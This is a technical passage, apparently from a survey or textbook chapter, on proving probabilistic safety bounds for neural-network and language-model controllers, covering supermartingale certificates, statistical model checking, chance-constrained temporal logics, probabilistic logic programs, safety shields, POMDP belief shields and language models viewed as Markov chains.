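One can also prove a bound without dividing the states at all, by finding a certificate. For safety, this is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every bad state, and in every other state satisfies

Σ P(s, s′) · V(s′) ≤ V(s).

The last condition means that the average value of V doesn't rise from one step to the next. Such a function is called a supermartingale. The probability that a run from state s reaches a bad state is at most V(s), because a greater probability would make the average rise above V(s).

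In the crossing example, let V be 1 for a crash, 0.25 when the car is late, 0.02 on the approach and 0 once it has stopped safely. From the late state, the average next value of V is 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, which is below 0.25. From the approach, it is 0.05 · 0.25 = 0.0125, which is below 0.02. This proves that the crash probability is at most 0.02 without solving any equations. The true value is 0.01.

For complicated systems, V can be a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a cycle in which a program trains V on sampled states and a solver then tries to prove the conditions for all states. Some versions train a controller together with its certificate. The method avoids the millions of cells in the aircraft study, but the solver needs the system's full model. A failed search is also inconclusive, because training may have missed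 a valid certificate.

### Simulation with a statistical guarantee

Simulation can replace exhaustive analysis. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) simulate many runs of an MDP, using the network to choose each action. The share of runs that meet the requirement estimates its probability. In their tests, each estimate was within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence. By the standard sampling formula, this precision requires at most about 18,400 runs from a given starting point, whatever the size of the model.

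One study used Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The network picks one of nine accelerations, including zero, and with probability 0.2 the road is too slippery for the choice to take effect. Repeated simulations from every cell of the track produced a map of the crash risk. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three tracks, but above 0.5 on large parts of the other two.

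The maps showed faults that did not appear in the training statistics. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, while the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line never learned to drive the upper part, because it had found the lower route first. Engineers can use such a map to start more training runs in the weak areas.

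The largest model had almost 150 million states. Larger tracks needed hardly any more runs per starting point, although each run took longer. Networks of medium quality took the longest to check, because their runs vary most between crashing and reaching the goal.

The method doesn't give certainty, and the 95% applies to each starting point separately. As with any sampling, ruling out rare failures takes many samples. Exhaustive model checking can take the worst case over unknown weather, but a simulator can't, because it needs a probability for everything the network doesn't decide.

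### A language model as the policy

The step-by-step construction needs only a network's outputs, so it also works for a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define the policy as

π(s) = O( f( I(s) ) ),

where I turns a state into a written prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the reply. For a 4-by-4 grid called Frozen Lake, the prompt explains the rules, gives the player's position and asks for one of four directions. The program builds the chain as before, with a prompt for each new state, and Storm checks a PCTL formula.

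The experiments tested five small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, on three tasks. On the frozen lake, the player must avoid four holes but moves in the intended direction only one time in three, and otherwise slips to one side. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not lose all money and shares. The table gives the probability of failure, with a network trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

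| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect safety score on the frozen lake is weak evidence that it plays well. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which matches a policy that answers UP in every state. A player following that policy slides back and forth along the top row forever, avoiding the holes without ever reaching the goal. Similarly, a trader who always holds would never go bankrupt. A safety query therefore needs to be paired with a query for the probability of completing the task.

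The results also depend as much on the prompt and the parser as on the model. The taxi controlled by DeepSeek never ran out of fuel, but two of the model's replies were faulty, and the parser uses a default action if it finds no valid one. Gross and colleagues didn't try to optimise the prompts, and results from such small models are weak evidence about larger ones.

The policy is memoryless, so each prompt contains only the current state. Most language-model agents keep a record of what they have done and read. Modeling such an agent this way would require including the record in the state, and the number of possible records grows with every step.

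The study also fixes the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred in normal use, then with most seeds the chain would contain only the safe answer, and the computed risk could be zero, as with the shortcut in Crazy Climber.

Ollama, the program that ran the models, gave no access to their token probabilities, the probabilities of each possible next piece of text. With those probabilities, the formula for random policies would work for one-word answers. It would be much harder to apply to DeepSeek-R1, which writes its reasoning first, because the probability of an action is then a sum over all the texts that could lead to it. An analyst could instead give the model the same prompt many times and compute an interval for each action's probability. This would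 multiply an already long running time, since DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours to answer for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

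## Probabilistic logics for uncertain outputs

In PCTL, probabilities apply to a system's runs. Each state either contains a pedestrian or doesn't, and only the transitions between states are random. A car can often predict its own motion fairly well, but it has only a neural network's estimate of whether a pedestrian is present. A logic for the car's requirements can therefore assign a probability to the proposition that a pedestrian is present.

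The two kinds of probability give different requirements even when the formulas look alike. Compare

P≥0.99 [ G *clear* ] and G ( Pr(*clear*) ≥ 0.99 ),

where *clear* means that the car isn't touching an obstacle. The first formula requires at least 99% of runs to be free of collisions from start to finish. The second requires that at every moment, according to the car's current estimates, it be clear of obstacles with probability at least 0.99. Over 100 moments, a car that only just met the second requirement could have a much lower chance of staying clear throughout, depending on how its errors at different moments are related. Without knowing this, a designer would need 0.9999 at each moment to be sure of 0.99 for the whole run, by the union bound.

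In *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, Jha, Raman and colleagues present C2TL, a logic that allows chance constraints in place of basic facts. A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a given probability. They argue that the temporal operators don't need probabilities, because perception concerns a single instant and the order in which a vehicle must visit places usually involves no uncertainty. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) present a very similar logic, probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*. Both logics extend signal temporal logic, whose basic facts are inequalities between real numbers, such as "the distance is at least 10 metres", and whose operators can have time limits.

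In other logics, formulas describe the whole distribution. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) mentions Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic, which can express requirements on a robot's probability distribution over its possible states.

### From a normal distribution to a safety margin

Suppose that a car's estimate of the distance D to an obstacle is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that D must be at least d with probability 1 − ε. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Then

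Pr(D ≥ d) = Φ( (m − d) / σ ).

This is at least 1 − ε exactly when (m − d)/σ ≥ z, where z is the number with Φ(z) = 1 − ε. Rearranging gives

m − z · σ ≥ d.

The probabilistic requirement is now an ordinary inequality with a safety margin of z standard deviations. Suppose the distance is estimated at 12 metres with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. For a probability of 0.9, z is 1.28, and since 12 − 1.28 · 1.5 = 10.08, the car meets the requirement "at least 10 metres". For a probability of 0.95, z is 1.645, which gives 9.53 metres, so the car fails. The probability that the distance is at least 10 metres is Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.91.

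Sadigh and Kapoor use the same calculation for a surface in space. A classifier learns a list of weights α that separates free points x from blocked ones, and x counts as free if αᵀx, the weighted sum of its coordinates, is negative. If the weights are normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the requirement Pr(αᵀx < 0) > 1 − ε becomes

μᵀx + z · √(xᵀΣx) < 0,

where the square root is the standard deviation of αᵀx. As long as ε is at most 0.5, the points that satisfy this inequality form a convex region, and standard programs can optimise a path within such a region efficiently. Formulas with "or", "eventually" or "until" also require yes-or-no variables, which make the problem harder.

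In these logics, a formula and its negation can both hold or both fail. If the way is clear with probability 0.6, neither "clear" nor "not clear" holds at a threshold of 0.95, and both hold at a threshold of 0.2. PrSTL therefore uses separate variables for a formula and its negation. Jha and colleagues focus on thresholds above 0.5, where the two can't both hold, and use only one variable.

### Planning with chance constraints

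In one simulation by Sadigh and Kapoor, a quadrotor flies to a target below a ceiling and must learn the ceiling's position from sensor readings. A formula requires it to stay below the ceiling with probability above 0.95, calculated from its current estimate of that position. The first estimate places the ceiling too high, so the initial plan satisfies the formula but would hit the real ceiling. New readings correct the estimate during the flight, and the quadrotor arrives safely.

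In another simulation, a car turns right at a red light while a second car approaches. If the planner treats the other car's speed as exact, the car turns first. If the speed has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the required probability is 0.8, the car waits.

Jha and colleagues plan paths among several walls and obstacles whose positions may differ slightly from the estimates. They use the union bound to divide the permitted risk among the constraints. A total risk of 0.01 on a single constraint requires z = 2.33, but if ten constraints share it equally, each requires z = 3.09, and every margin grows by a third. Most of this extra margin is wasted on walls the vehicle never approaches. A second version of the method therefore moves the unused risk to the constraints that limit the path, which shortened the path by 6% in one example.

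With a permitted risk of 0.01, the planned path hit something in 8 of 10,000 simulations, a rate of 0.0008. When a car had to overtake a lorry that might change lanes, the permitted risk was 0.015 and the observed rate was 0.0004. In the first test, the simulations drew the wall positions from the same normal distributions that the planner used. The result therefore shows that the conversion to inequalities is conservative, but provides no evidence that a real sensor's errors follow those distributions.

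### Rules over a network's outputs

Many requirements combine several facts. A car should brake if there is a pedestrian or if the light is red, and separate networks may estimate the two. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, can express this as

```
0.1::pedestrian.
0.3::red_light.
brake :- pedestrian.
brake :- red_light.
```

The first two lines are facts with their probabilities, and the symbol `:-` means "if". Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so a world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

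| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.03 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.07 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63 | No |

The probability of "brake" is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it follows from the rules, 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.37. Computing such a sum is called weighted model counting.

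*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a neural network. The network computes new probabilities for each image, while the rules stay the same. Because the final probability consists of sums and products, a program can calculate how it changes with each network weight and train the network through the rules. A popular test of such systems trains them on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum.

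TaxiNet's confusion matrix gives the probability of an output given the truth, which suits analysis before deployment, whereas a neural predicate gives the probability of a fact given the image, which suits decisions on the road. This probability also depends on how common the fact is. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 95% of images that show one and in 5% of images that don't. If 1% of images show a pedestrian, a report is correct with probability 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16. Near a school, where 10% of images might show one, the probability is 0.68.

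The figure of 0.37 assumes that the two events are independent. If the analyst knows only their separate probabilities, "brake" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.4. It is 0.3 if pedestrians appear only when the light is red, and 0.4 if the two never occur together. The upper limit is the sum from Boole's inequality, which is exact when the events exclude each other. Jha and colleagues write that the sum is exact for independent events, but those give 0.37.

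The range is narrow because the rule contains an "or". For a conclusion that requires both facts, assuming independence gives 0.03, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. That range is wide, like the one for TaxiNet's joint errors in position and heading.

### The dispute over independence

Assuming that facts are independent reduces the number of probabilities a system needs. A system with 40 yes-or-no facts needs 40 probabilities if they are independent, but about 1.1 trillion to describe every possible dependence. Most probabilistic systems in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, assume that the facts in a given image are independent.

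Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that it also distorts training. In their example, a network looks at a traffic light and assigns high probabilities to both "red" and "green". A rule forbids both at once. If the network's probabilities are r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − r · g, and training minimises

−log(1 − r · g).

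This quantity, the semantic loss, reaches its minimum only if r or g is zero. The network therefore learns to be certain that one particular light is off, although the image gives no reason to choose that one. It can't learn "either red or green, equally likely", because r = g = 0.5 would give the forbidden combination a probability of 0.25. It has also been proved more generally that the loss is lowest only when the network is certain of enough facts to guarantee the rule regardless of the others. So training through logical rules can itself make a network overconfident.

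*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that this result comes from an unusual definition of the semantic loss that omits negative examples, so it doesn't apply directly to standard systems. In the paper's experiments, assuming independence even helped, by avoiding a "winner-take-all" effect that appears when training data only narrow the answer down to several options.

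*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) then examined when the assumption is appropriate. If the image determines every fact, the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, and independent probabilities can express them, though training may still fail to find them. If the image leaves some facts uncertain, as when something blocks part of a car's view, independent probabilities generally can't express the correct ones.

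For verification, this last point matters more than the dispute about training. Suppose a child has run behind one of two parked vans, and the camera can't show which. A network that gives each van a probability of 0.5 is right about each. The child is certainly behind one of them, but if the two events are treated as independent, the probability that someone is behind at least one van is only 0.75. ProbLog can give the correct answer of 1 by representing the vans as a single choice between two exclusive options, but the programmer has to foresee the dependence and write it into the program.

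### Shields that reweight actions

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use such programs to correct a policy. An ordinary shield rejects unsafe actions, which requires a yes-or-no verdict on each. If a sensor gives a probability of 0.4 that there is fire ahead, the shield they compare with rounds this to "no fire". Their own shield keeps the 0.4 and uses the rules to derive P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. It then changes the policy π to

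π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) = Σ P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s), summed over all actions, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, π⁺ is the original policy on the condition that the action is safe.

In their driving example, there is an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards it causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose for simplicity that the only other action is braking, which is always safe, and that the original policy picks each with probability 0.5. Then P_π(safe | s) = 0.5 · 0.28 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.64, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

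Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the program's own probabilities. This guarantee is only relative to the original policy. If the original accelerated with probability 0.99, the shielded policy would still do so with probability 0.97. They therefore add a penalty for unsafe policies during training, and find that the shield and the penalty together lead to fewer violations than either alone.

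The experiments used two grid games, in which the player collects stars and avoids fire, and a car racing game. Each policy trained for 600,000 steps, and every experiment was repeated with five random seeds. With noisy sensors, the method committed 51.3% fewer safety violations during training than a standard learning algorithm without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rejects actions. It also earned slightly higher rewards. The noisy sensors were networks with an accuracy above 99%, so the experiments don't show how the method performs with less accurate ones.

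In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum, so the shield could misclassify actions. The probabilistic shield used the same sensors and halved the violations, probably because training also adjusts the policy to what actually happens.

Safety in the next step is a much weaker property than the temporal requirements of C2TL. The rules can look further ahead, but the calculation then grows quickly. Yang and colleagues report the following for one of the grid games.

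| Steps ahead | Sensor facts | Circuit size | Seconds to evaluate | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | No result |

Compiling the rules into a circuit avoids listing every world, and computing a probability then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. As with a confusion matrix, the size of the neural network hardly affects the time, but the number of facts and the way the rules connect them do.

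Exact inference was still a bottleneck in 2025 and 2026. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) explains that DeepProbLog first derives a formula listing the combinations of facts that imply a conclusion. There are ten combinations for two handwritten digits that add up to 9, but 10,000 for two four-digit numbers that add up to 9,999. The paper applies a different method of guiding inference to such programs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on the work of Yang and colleagues, notes that looking several steps ahead is possible but may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

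### When the reported probabilities are wrong

All these logics take the network's probabilities as given, so errors in them affect the result even when the calculation is exact. If two independent facts have probabilities p and r, the probability of "brake" is p + r − p · r. If r is 0.3 and the network reports a pedestrian with probability 0.1 when the true probability is 0.2, the logic computes 0.37 instead of the correct 0.44. The input error of 0.1 leads to an error of 0.1 · (1 − 0.3) = 0.07 in the result.

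Relative errors multiply when a conclusion requires several facts at once. If an accident requires four independent misses, and the network's estimate for each is half the true probability, the computed risk is one sixteenth of the true risk.

Chance constraints are most sensitive to errors in the assumed standard deviation when the permitted risk is small. Suppose the true standard deviation of a distance estimate is twice the assumed one. A margin meant to allow a risk of 0.1 then allows 0.26, or 2.6 times as much. A margin meant to allow 0.001 allows 0.061, or 61 times as much. Jha and colleagues tested permitted risks of one in a million and lower, but at one in a million a doubled standard deviation would make the real risk about 9,000 times the permitted one.

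A shield has the same weakness. In the driving example, if the network assigned the obstacle a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the shield would calculate a 0.91 probability that accelerating is safe and lower the probability of accelerating only from 0.5 to 0.48.

A change of surroundings can have the same effect on a calibrated network. If the car still used the ordinary-road figure of 0.16 near the school, and the probability of a red light were 0.3, it would compute a probability of 0.41 for "brake" instead of the correct 0.78.

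One remedy is to replace each probability with an interval. If the probability of a pedestrian is between 0.05 and 0.2 and that of a red light is between 0.25 and 0.35, the probability of "brake" is between 0.29 and 0.48 under independence, and between 0.25 and 0.55 without it. Developers can also test the conclusion instead of the facts, by collecting labelled images for which the program computed a probability near 0.37 and counting how often the car should have braked. This test detects both wrong probabilities and wrong assumptions about dependence, but developers have to repeat it for every rule whose result matters.

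## Controllers designed for an unreliable perception network

Measured error rates can help to choose a controller as well as to judge one. If a network is often wrong about certain inputs, a good controller will wait or slow down when those inputs occur. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for such controllers automatically.

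The running example is a robot that drives between waypoints, for instance in a warehouse, while another vehicle moves around. At each waypoint, a network uses the other vehicle's position, direction and speed to predict whether the two are on a collision course. The controller then decides whether to drive on or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing without a collision, and should take as little time as possible.

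### Sorting outputs by reliability

DeepDECS begins with one or more checks that run alongside the network. In the case studies, one check passes if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and another passes if no small change to the input would change the label. With n checks, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, each with its own confusion matrix. Unlike TaxiNet's guard, which discards suspicious images, DeepDECS keeps every output and lets the controller respond differently depending on which checks passed.

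For the robot, 59% of 49,000 test cases passed the confidence check. When the vehicles were not on a collision course, the network was right in 95% of the cases that passed and 50% of those that failed.

Let C_v(k, k′) be the number of test cases with true class k, label k′ and check result v. The model uses the probabilities

p(k, k′, v) = C_v(k, k′) / (the number of all test cases with true class k),

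which add up to 1 for each true class. The published counts give the values below. The last column also uses the model's assumption that a nearby vehicle is on a collision course with probability 0.25.

| Label | Check | Probability if on collision course | Probability if not | Probability of a collision course, given this report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | passed | 0.410 | 0.029 | 0.82 |
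| Collision | failed | 0.496 | 0.195 | 0.46 |
| Clear | failed | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| Clear | passed | 0.032 | 0.579 | 0.02 |

Without the check, the controller could distinguish only two kinds of report. A doubtful "clear" is wrong five times as often as a confident one, and the check lets the controller rely on the confident report and act more cautiously after the doubtful one.

### Searching for a controller

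The next stage starts from a Markov chain in which the controller knows the true situation. A program adds the label and the check result to each state, using the probabilities above. The true class stays in the model because it determines whether the robot collides, but the controller's choice may depend only on the label and the check result.

The unknowns are now the probabilities of waiting after each kind of report. With one check there are four, and trying each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers. For each, PRISM computes the probability of a journey without collision and the expected time. Computing the expected time requires an extension of PCTL in which states and transitions have costs. The program discards controllers that break the limit of 0.9 and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other is better on one of the two measures without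 being worse on the other.

A hand calculation for one waypoint shows how much the check is worth. In the published model, another vehicle is nearby with probability 0.8. Driving on takes 9.95 seconds, each wait adds 5 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57. Suppose that, with a vehicle nearby, the controller waits with probability w and drives on into a collision with probability c. After a wait the robot looks again, so the collision probability x satisfies

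x = 0.8 · (c + w · x), which gives x = 0.8 · c / (1 − 0.8 · w).

| Controller | Collision probability | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 0.200 | 10.5 s |
| Waits after every "collision" | 0.028 | 12.3 s |
| Waits unless the report is a confident "clear" | 0.012 | 14.0 s |
| Has no check; waits after every "collision" and 83% of "clear" reports | 0.012 | 22.6 s |

The last two controllers are equally safe, but the one without the check takes about 60% longer because it has no way to identify which "clear" reports need rechecking. Both the model and the calculation treat the network's errors before and after a wait as independent.

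### What the case studies found

The second case study concerns a partly automated car whose driver must stay ready to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected total risk must stay below 100 and the expected total nuisance below 6,000, on scales defined in the model.

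There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the researchers ran a genetic algorithm for five hours on five processors. The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. It may miss the best controllers, but PRISM still checks each one the algorithm returns.

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the average distance between the best results possible with perfect perception and the nearest results DeepDECS achieved. For the driver system, it was 300 without checks, 48 with the confidence check, 78 with the robustness check and 41 with both, so either check alone gave most of the improvement. For the robot, it fell from 0.20 without checks to 0.11 with both.

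Controllers were also designed as if the network were always right. For the driver system, none of their predicted results met both limits, and their actual results differed from the predictions.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that an extra check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. Even a check that was always wrong would help, because the controller could reverse its result. However, the proof assumes the probabilities are exact. In practice, each extra check splits the test data into smaller groups, so each rate is estimated from fewer examples, and DeepDECS uses these rates without confidence intervals. The guarantee also holds only in conditions like those of the test data.

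### Belief states

DeepDECS controllers react only to the latest report. But a "clear" report that comes just after a "collision" report is more open to doubt. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) describe controllers that can use the whole history of reports.

A POMDP has states, actions and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), as in an MDP, plus a set of observations and a probability Z(o | s) of observing o in state s. If the observations are a network's outputs, the rows of its confusion matrix give Z. The controller receives only the observations. It can summarise its past observations and actions in a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the system is in state s.

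After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N,

where the sum runs over all previous states s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has just received a doubtful "collision" report, so its belief in a collision course is 0.46. It waits. Assume, for illustration, that a vehicle on a collision course stays on one with probability 0.6, and that a vehicle on a harmless course moves onto a collision course with probability 0.2. Before the next report, the belief is

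0.46 · 0.6 + 0.54 · 0.2 = 0.384.

The next report is a confident "clear", which has probability 0.032 on a collision course and 0.579 otherwise. The new belief is

0.384 · 0.032 / (0.384 · 0.032 + 0.616 · 0.579) = 0.033.

This is almost twice the 0.018 that the robot would calculate if it forgot the earlier warning.

### Why POMDPs are hard to solve

In an MDP with a reachability requirement, an optimal policy needs only one fixed action per state. In a POMDP, the best action depends on the belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. For a system with 16 states, a belief has 15 numbers that can vary freely. Listing histories instead doesn't help much, because three actions and 16 observations give 48 possible continuations at each step and about 4 · 10³³ histories of 20 steps.

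Linear programming solves the MDP problem in time that grows moderately with the size of the model. For POMDPs without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Practical programs therefore compute bounds or restrict the policies they consider. DeepDECS considers only controllers that respond to the latest report alone. Calinescu and colleagues considered using a POMDP but found that existing model checkers could not handle their combination of limits and objectives.

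Yan, Norman, Parker, Kwiatkowska and colleagues model the network itself instead of using measured error rates. Their neuro-symbolic POMDPs assume that the network is a known function from a few continuous quantities, such as position and speed, to a finite set of labels. A program can then divide the state space into flat-sided regions in which the label is constant, and use them to bound the best expected reward. They applied the method to small models of car parking and aircraft collision avoidance, in which the controller is uncertain about the exact state because many states share a label. The method does not suit a network that reads camera images.

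### A shield for sets of possible states

A shield blocks actions that are too risky and lets any controller propose them, which avoids the search for an optimal policy. With perfect perception, a model checker can compute the permitted actions for each state in advance. An action is permitted if some policy can then keep the probability of failure within the next few steps below a threshold.

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues applies these lists when perception is uncertain. Conformal prediction turns the network's output into a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is on the list for every state in the set. For example, if the plane could be left or right of the centre line and a left turn is permitted in only one of those states, the shield blocks the turn.

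They tested the shield on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway, with 15 position and heading classes and 5,500 camera images. To model-check the shielded system, they measured how often the network produced each set of states for each true state. These frequencies form a confusion matrix whose columns are sets of states instead of single labels. PRISM then computed the probabilities of failing, of getting stuck without a permitted action, and of completing up to 30 steps.

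A higher coverage probability made failures rarer but the sets larger, so fewer actions were safe for every state in a set. With a coverage of 0.95, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that relied on the network's single best estimate. With 0.99 or 0.995, it did so less often because it frequently got stuck.

The paper proves a bound on the failure probability only for perfect perception, and only if the system never gets stuck. With a risk threshold of 0.1 per action, the bound over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96, which is too weak to be very useful. For imperfect perception, the evidence comes from model-checking the measured system.

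### A shield for uncertain beliefs

The conformal sets don't account for history or distinguish a likely state from a barely possible one. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use beliefs instead. They assume that the transition probabilities are known and estimate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each observation probability Z(o | s). Because the observation probabilities are uncertain, the same history is compatible with many beliefs.

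In a two-state example from the paper, the current belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The latest observation has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The system doesn't move. The smallest and largest possible new beliefs in state 1 are

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.54

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 0.87.

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield must use 0.54 as the probability that the action is safe. The shield permits the action if the required probability is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6.

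In larger models, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. The program uses linear programming to find a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability, and these limits define a simpler region that contains the exact set. The simplification is conservative because a larger region can make the shield block more actions, but never fewer.

The guarantee says that, with probability at least λ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

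(βγ)^H.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- β is the required probability that a permitted action is on the perfect-perception list for the true state. It must hold for every belief in the region.
- γ is the smallest probability that an action on the list keeps the system in the safe set for one more step.
- H is the number of steps.
- λ is the confidence level for all the intervals together.

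At each step, the shield picks a suitable action with probability at least β, and this action preserves safety with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives the formula (βγ)ᴴ. Even if βγ is 0.99, the guarantee for 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A guarantee of 0.99 over 100 steps requires βγ to be about 0.9999.

With 16 states and 16 observations there are 256 intervals, so a λ as high as 0.95 also requires an error probability of only 0.0002 for each interval. The observation probabilities can change from step to step, but only within the intervals, so the model would not cover the foggy days in the earlier detector example.

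### When no action is permitted

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on a TaxiNet model based on the published confusion matrices. Each shield controlled 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. The table shows the setting with the fewest failures for each shield.

| Information the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Which states are possible, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |
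| One belief, from the measured rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All beliefs allowed by the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

With β = 0.9 and γ = 1, the interval shield's guarantee was 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, while 74.5% of its runs avoided failure. Its advantage over a single belief is uncertain because each was tested in 200 runs. When the researchers raised β to 0.95, the interval shield's failure rate rose to 34%, which may be partly chance.

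A shield's setting matters as much as the choice of shield. With β = 0.9, the single-belief shield failed in 36% of runs and got stuck in only 1%, so it completed 63%, more than the interval shield. In a separate comparison using simulated taxiing data, the conformal shield got stuck in 85.5% of runs at a coverage of 0.995. At 0.95 it never got stuck, but it failed in 75% of runs. The interval shield took 83 milliseconds per decision for TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield, and could not handle a model with 344 states.

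A designer can prevent a shield from getting stuck by always permitting the least risky action. Scarbro and colleagues point out that this removes the overall guarantee, since even the least risky action may be very dangerous. The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they make risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them.

Whether getting stuck is acceptable depends on the fallback. A taxiing plane can stop and hand control to the pilot, but a plane in the air can't stop. If the fallback fails with probability f, the total failure probability in the TaxiNet experiment would be 0.085 + 0.915 · f with the shield that uses only the latest output, and 0.255 + 0.215 · f with the interval shield. The first is lower if f is below about 0.24, but that shield never completes a run and would need the fallback in 91.5% of runs.

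## Language models as Markov chains

At every step, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), while TaxiNet's controller chooses among three actions. After each choice, the model uses the longer text to compute new probabilities for the next token. Analysts have to estimate a camera network's probabilities from test data, but they can use a language model's directly if they have access to them.

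*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that text generation by a language model is exactly a Markov chain. The state is the text in the model's context window, which holds at most a fixed number K of tokens. The probabilities of the next token depend only on this text, because the model reads nothing else. The next state is the same text with the new token added at the end and, if the window was already full, the oldest token removed.

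If the vocabulary has T tokens, the number of states is

T + T² + … + T^K.

With two tokens and a window of three, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each possible text. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network of this size on a sequence of zeros and ones, ran it on all 14 texts and wrote down the complete transition table. Nobody can do this for an ordinary language model, because 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 give about 10^4699 states. Each state leads to at most one other state per token, so most entries in the table are zero, but the table for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, still has about 10^9632 nonzero entries.

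In the exact chain, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that never stopped would, with probability 1, eventually write every text that fits in its window, including any forbidden sentence. Analysts who check a requirement on generated text therefore have to limit the number of tokens or include a token that ends the text.

How quickly the chain moves through its states depends on the temperature, the number by which the program divides the scores before applying softmax. The lower the temperature, the more the program favours the most likely tokens. The 14-state chain took about 30 steps to settle into its long-run distribution at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but at 0.2 it hadn't settled after a million steps.

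### A tree of likely texts

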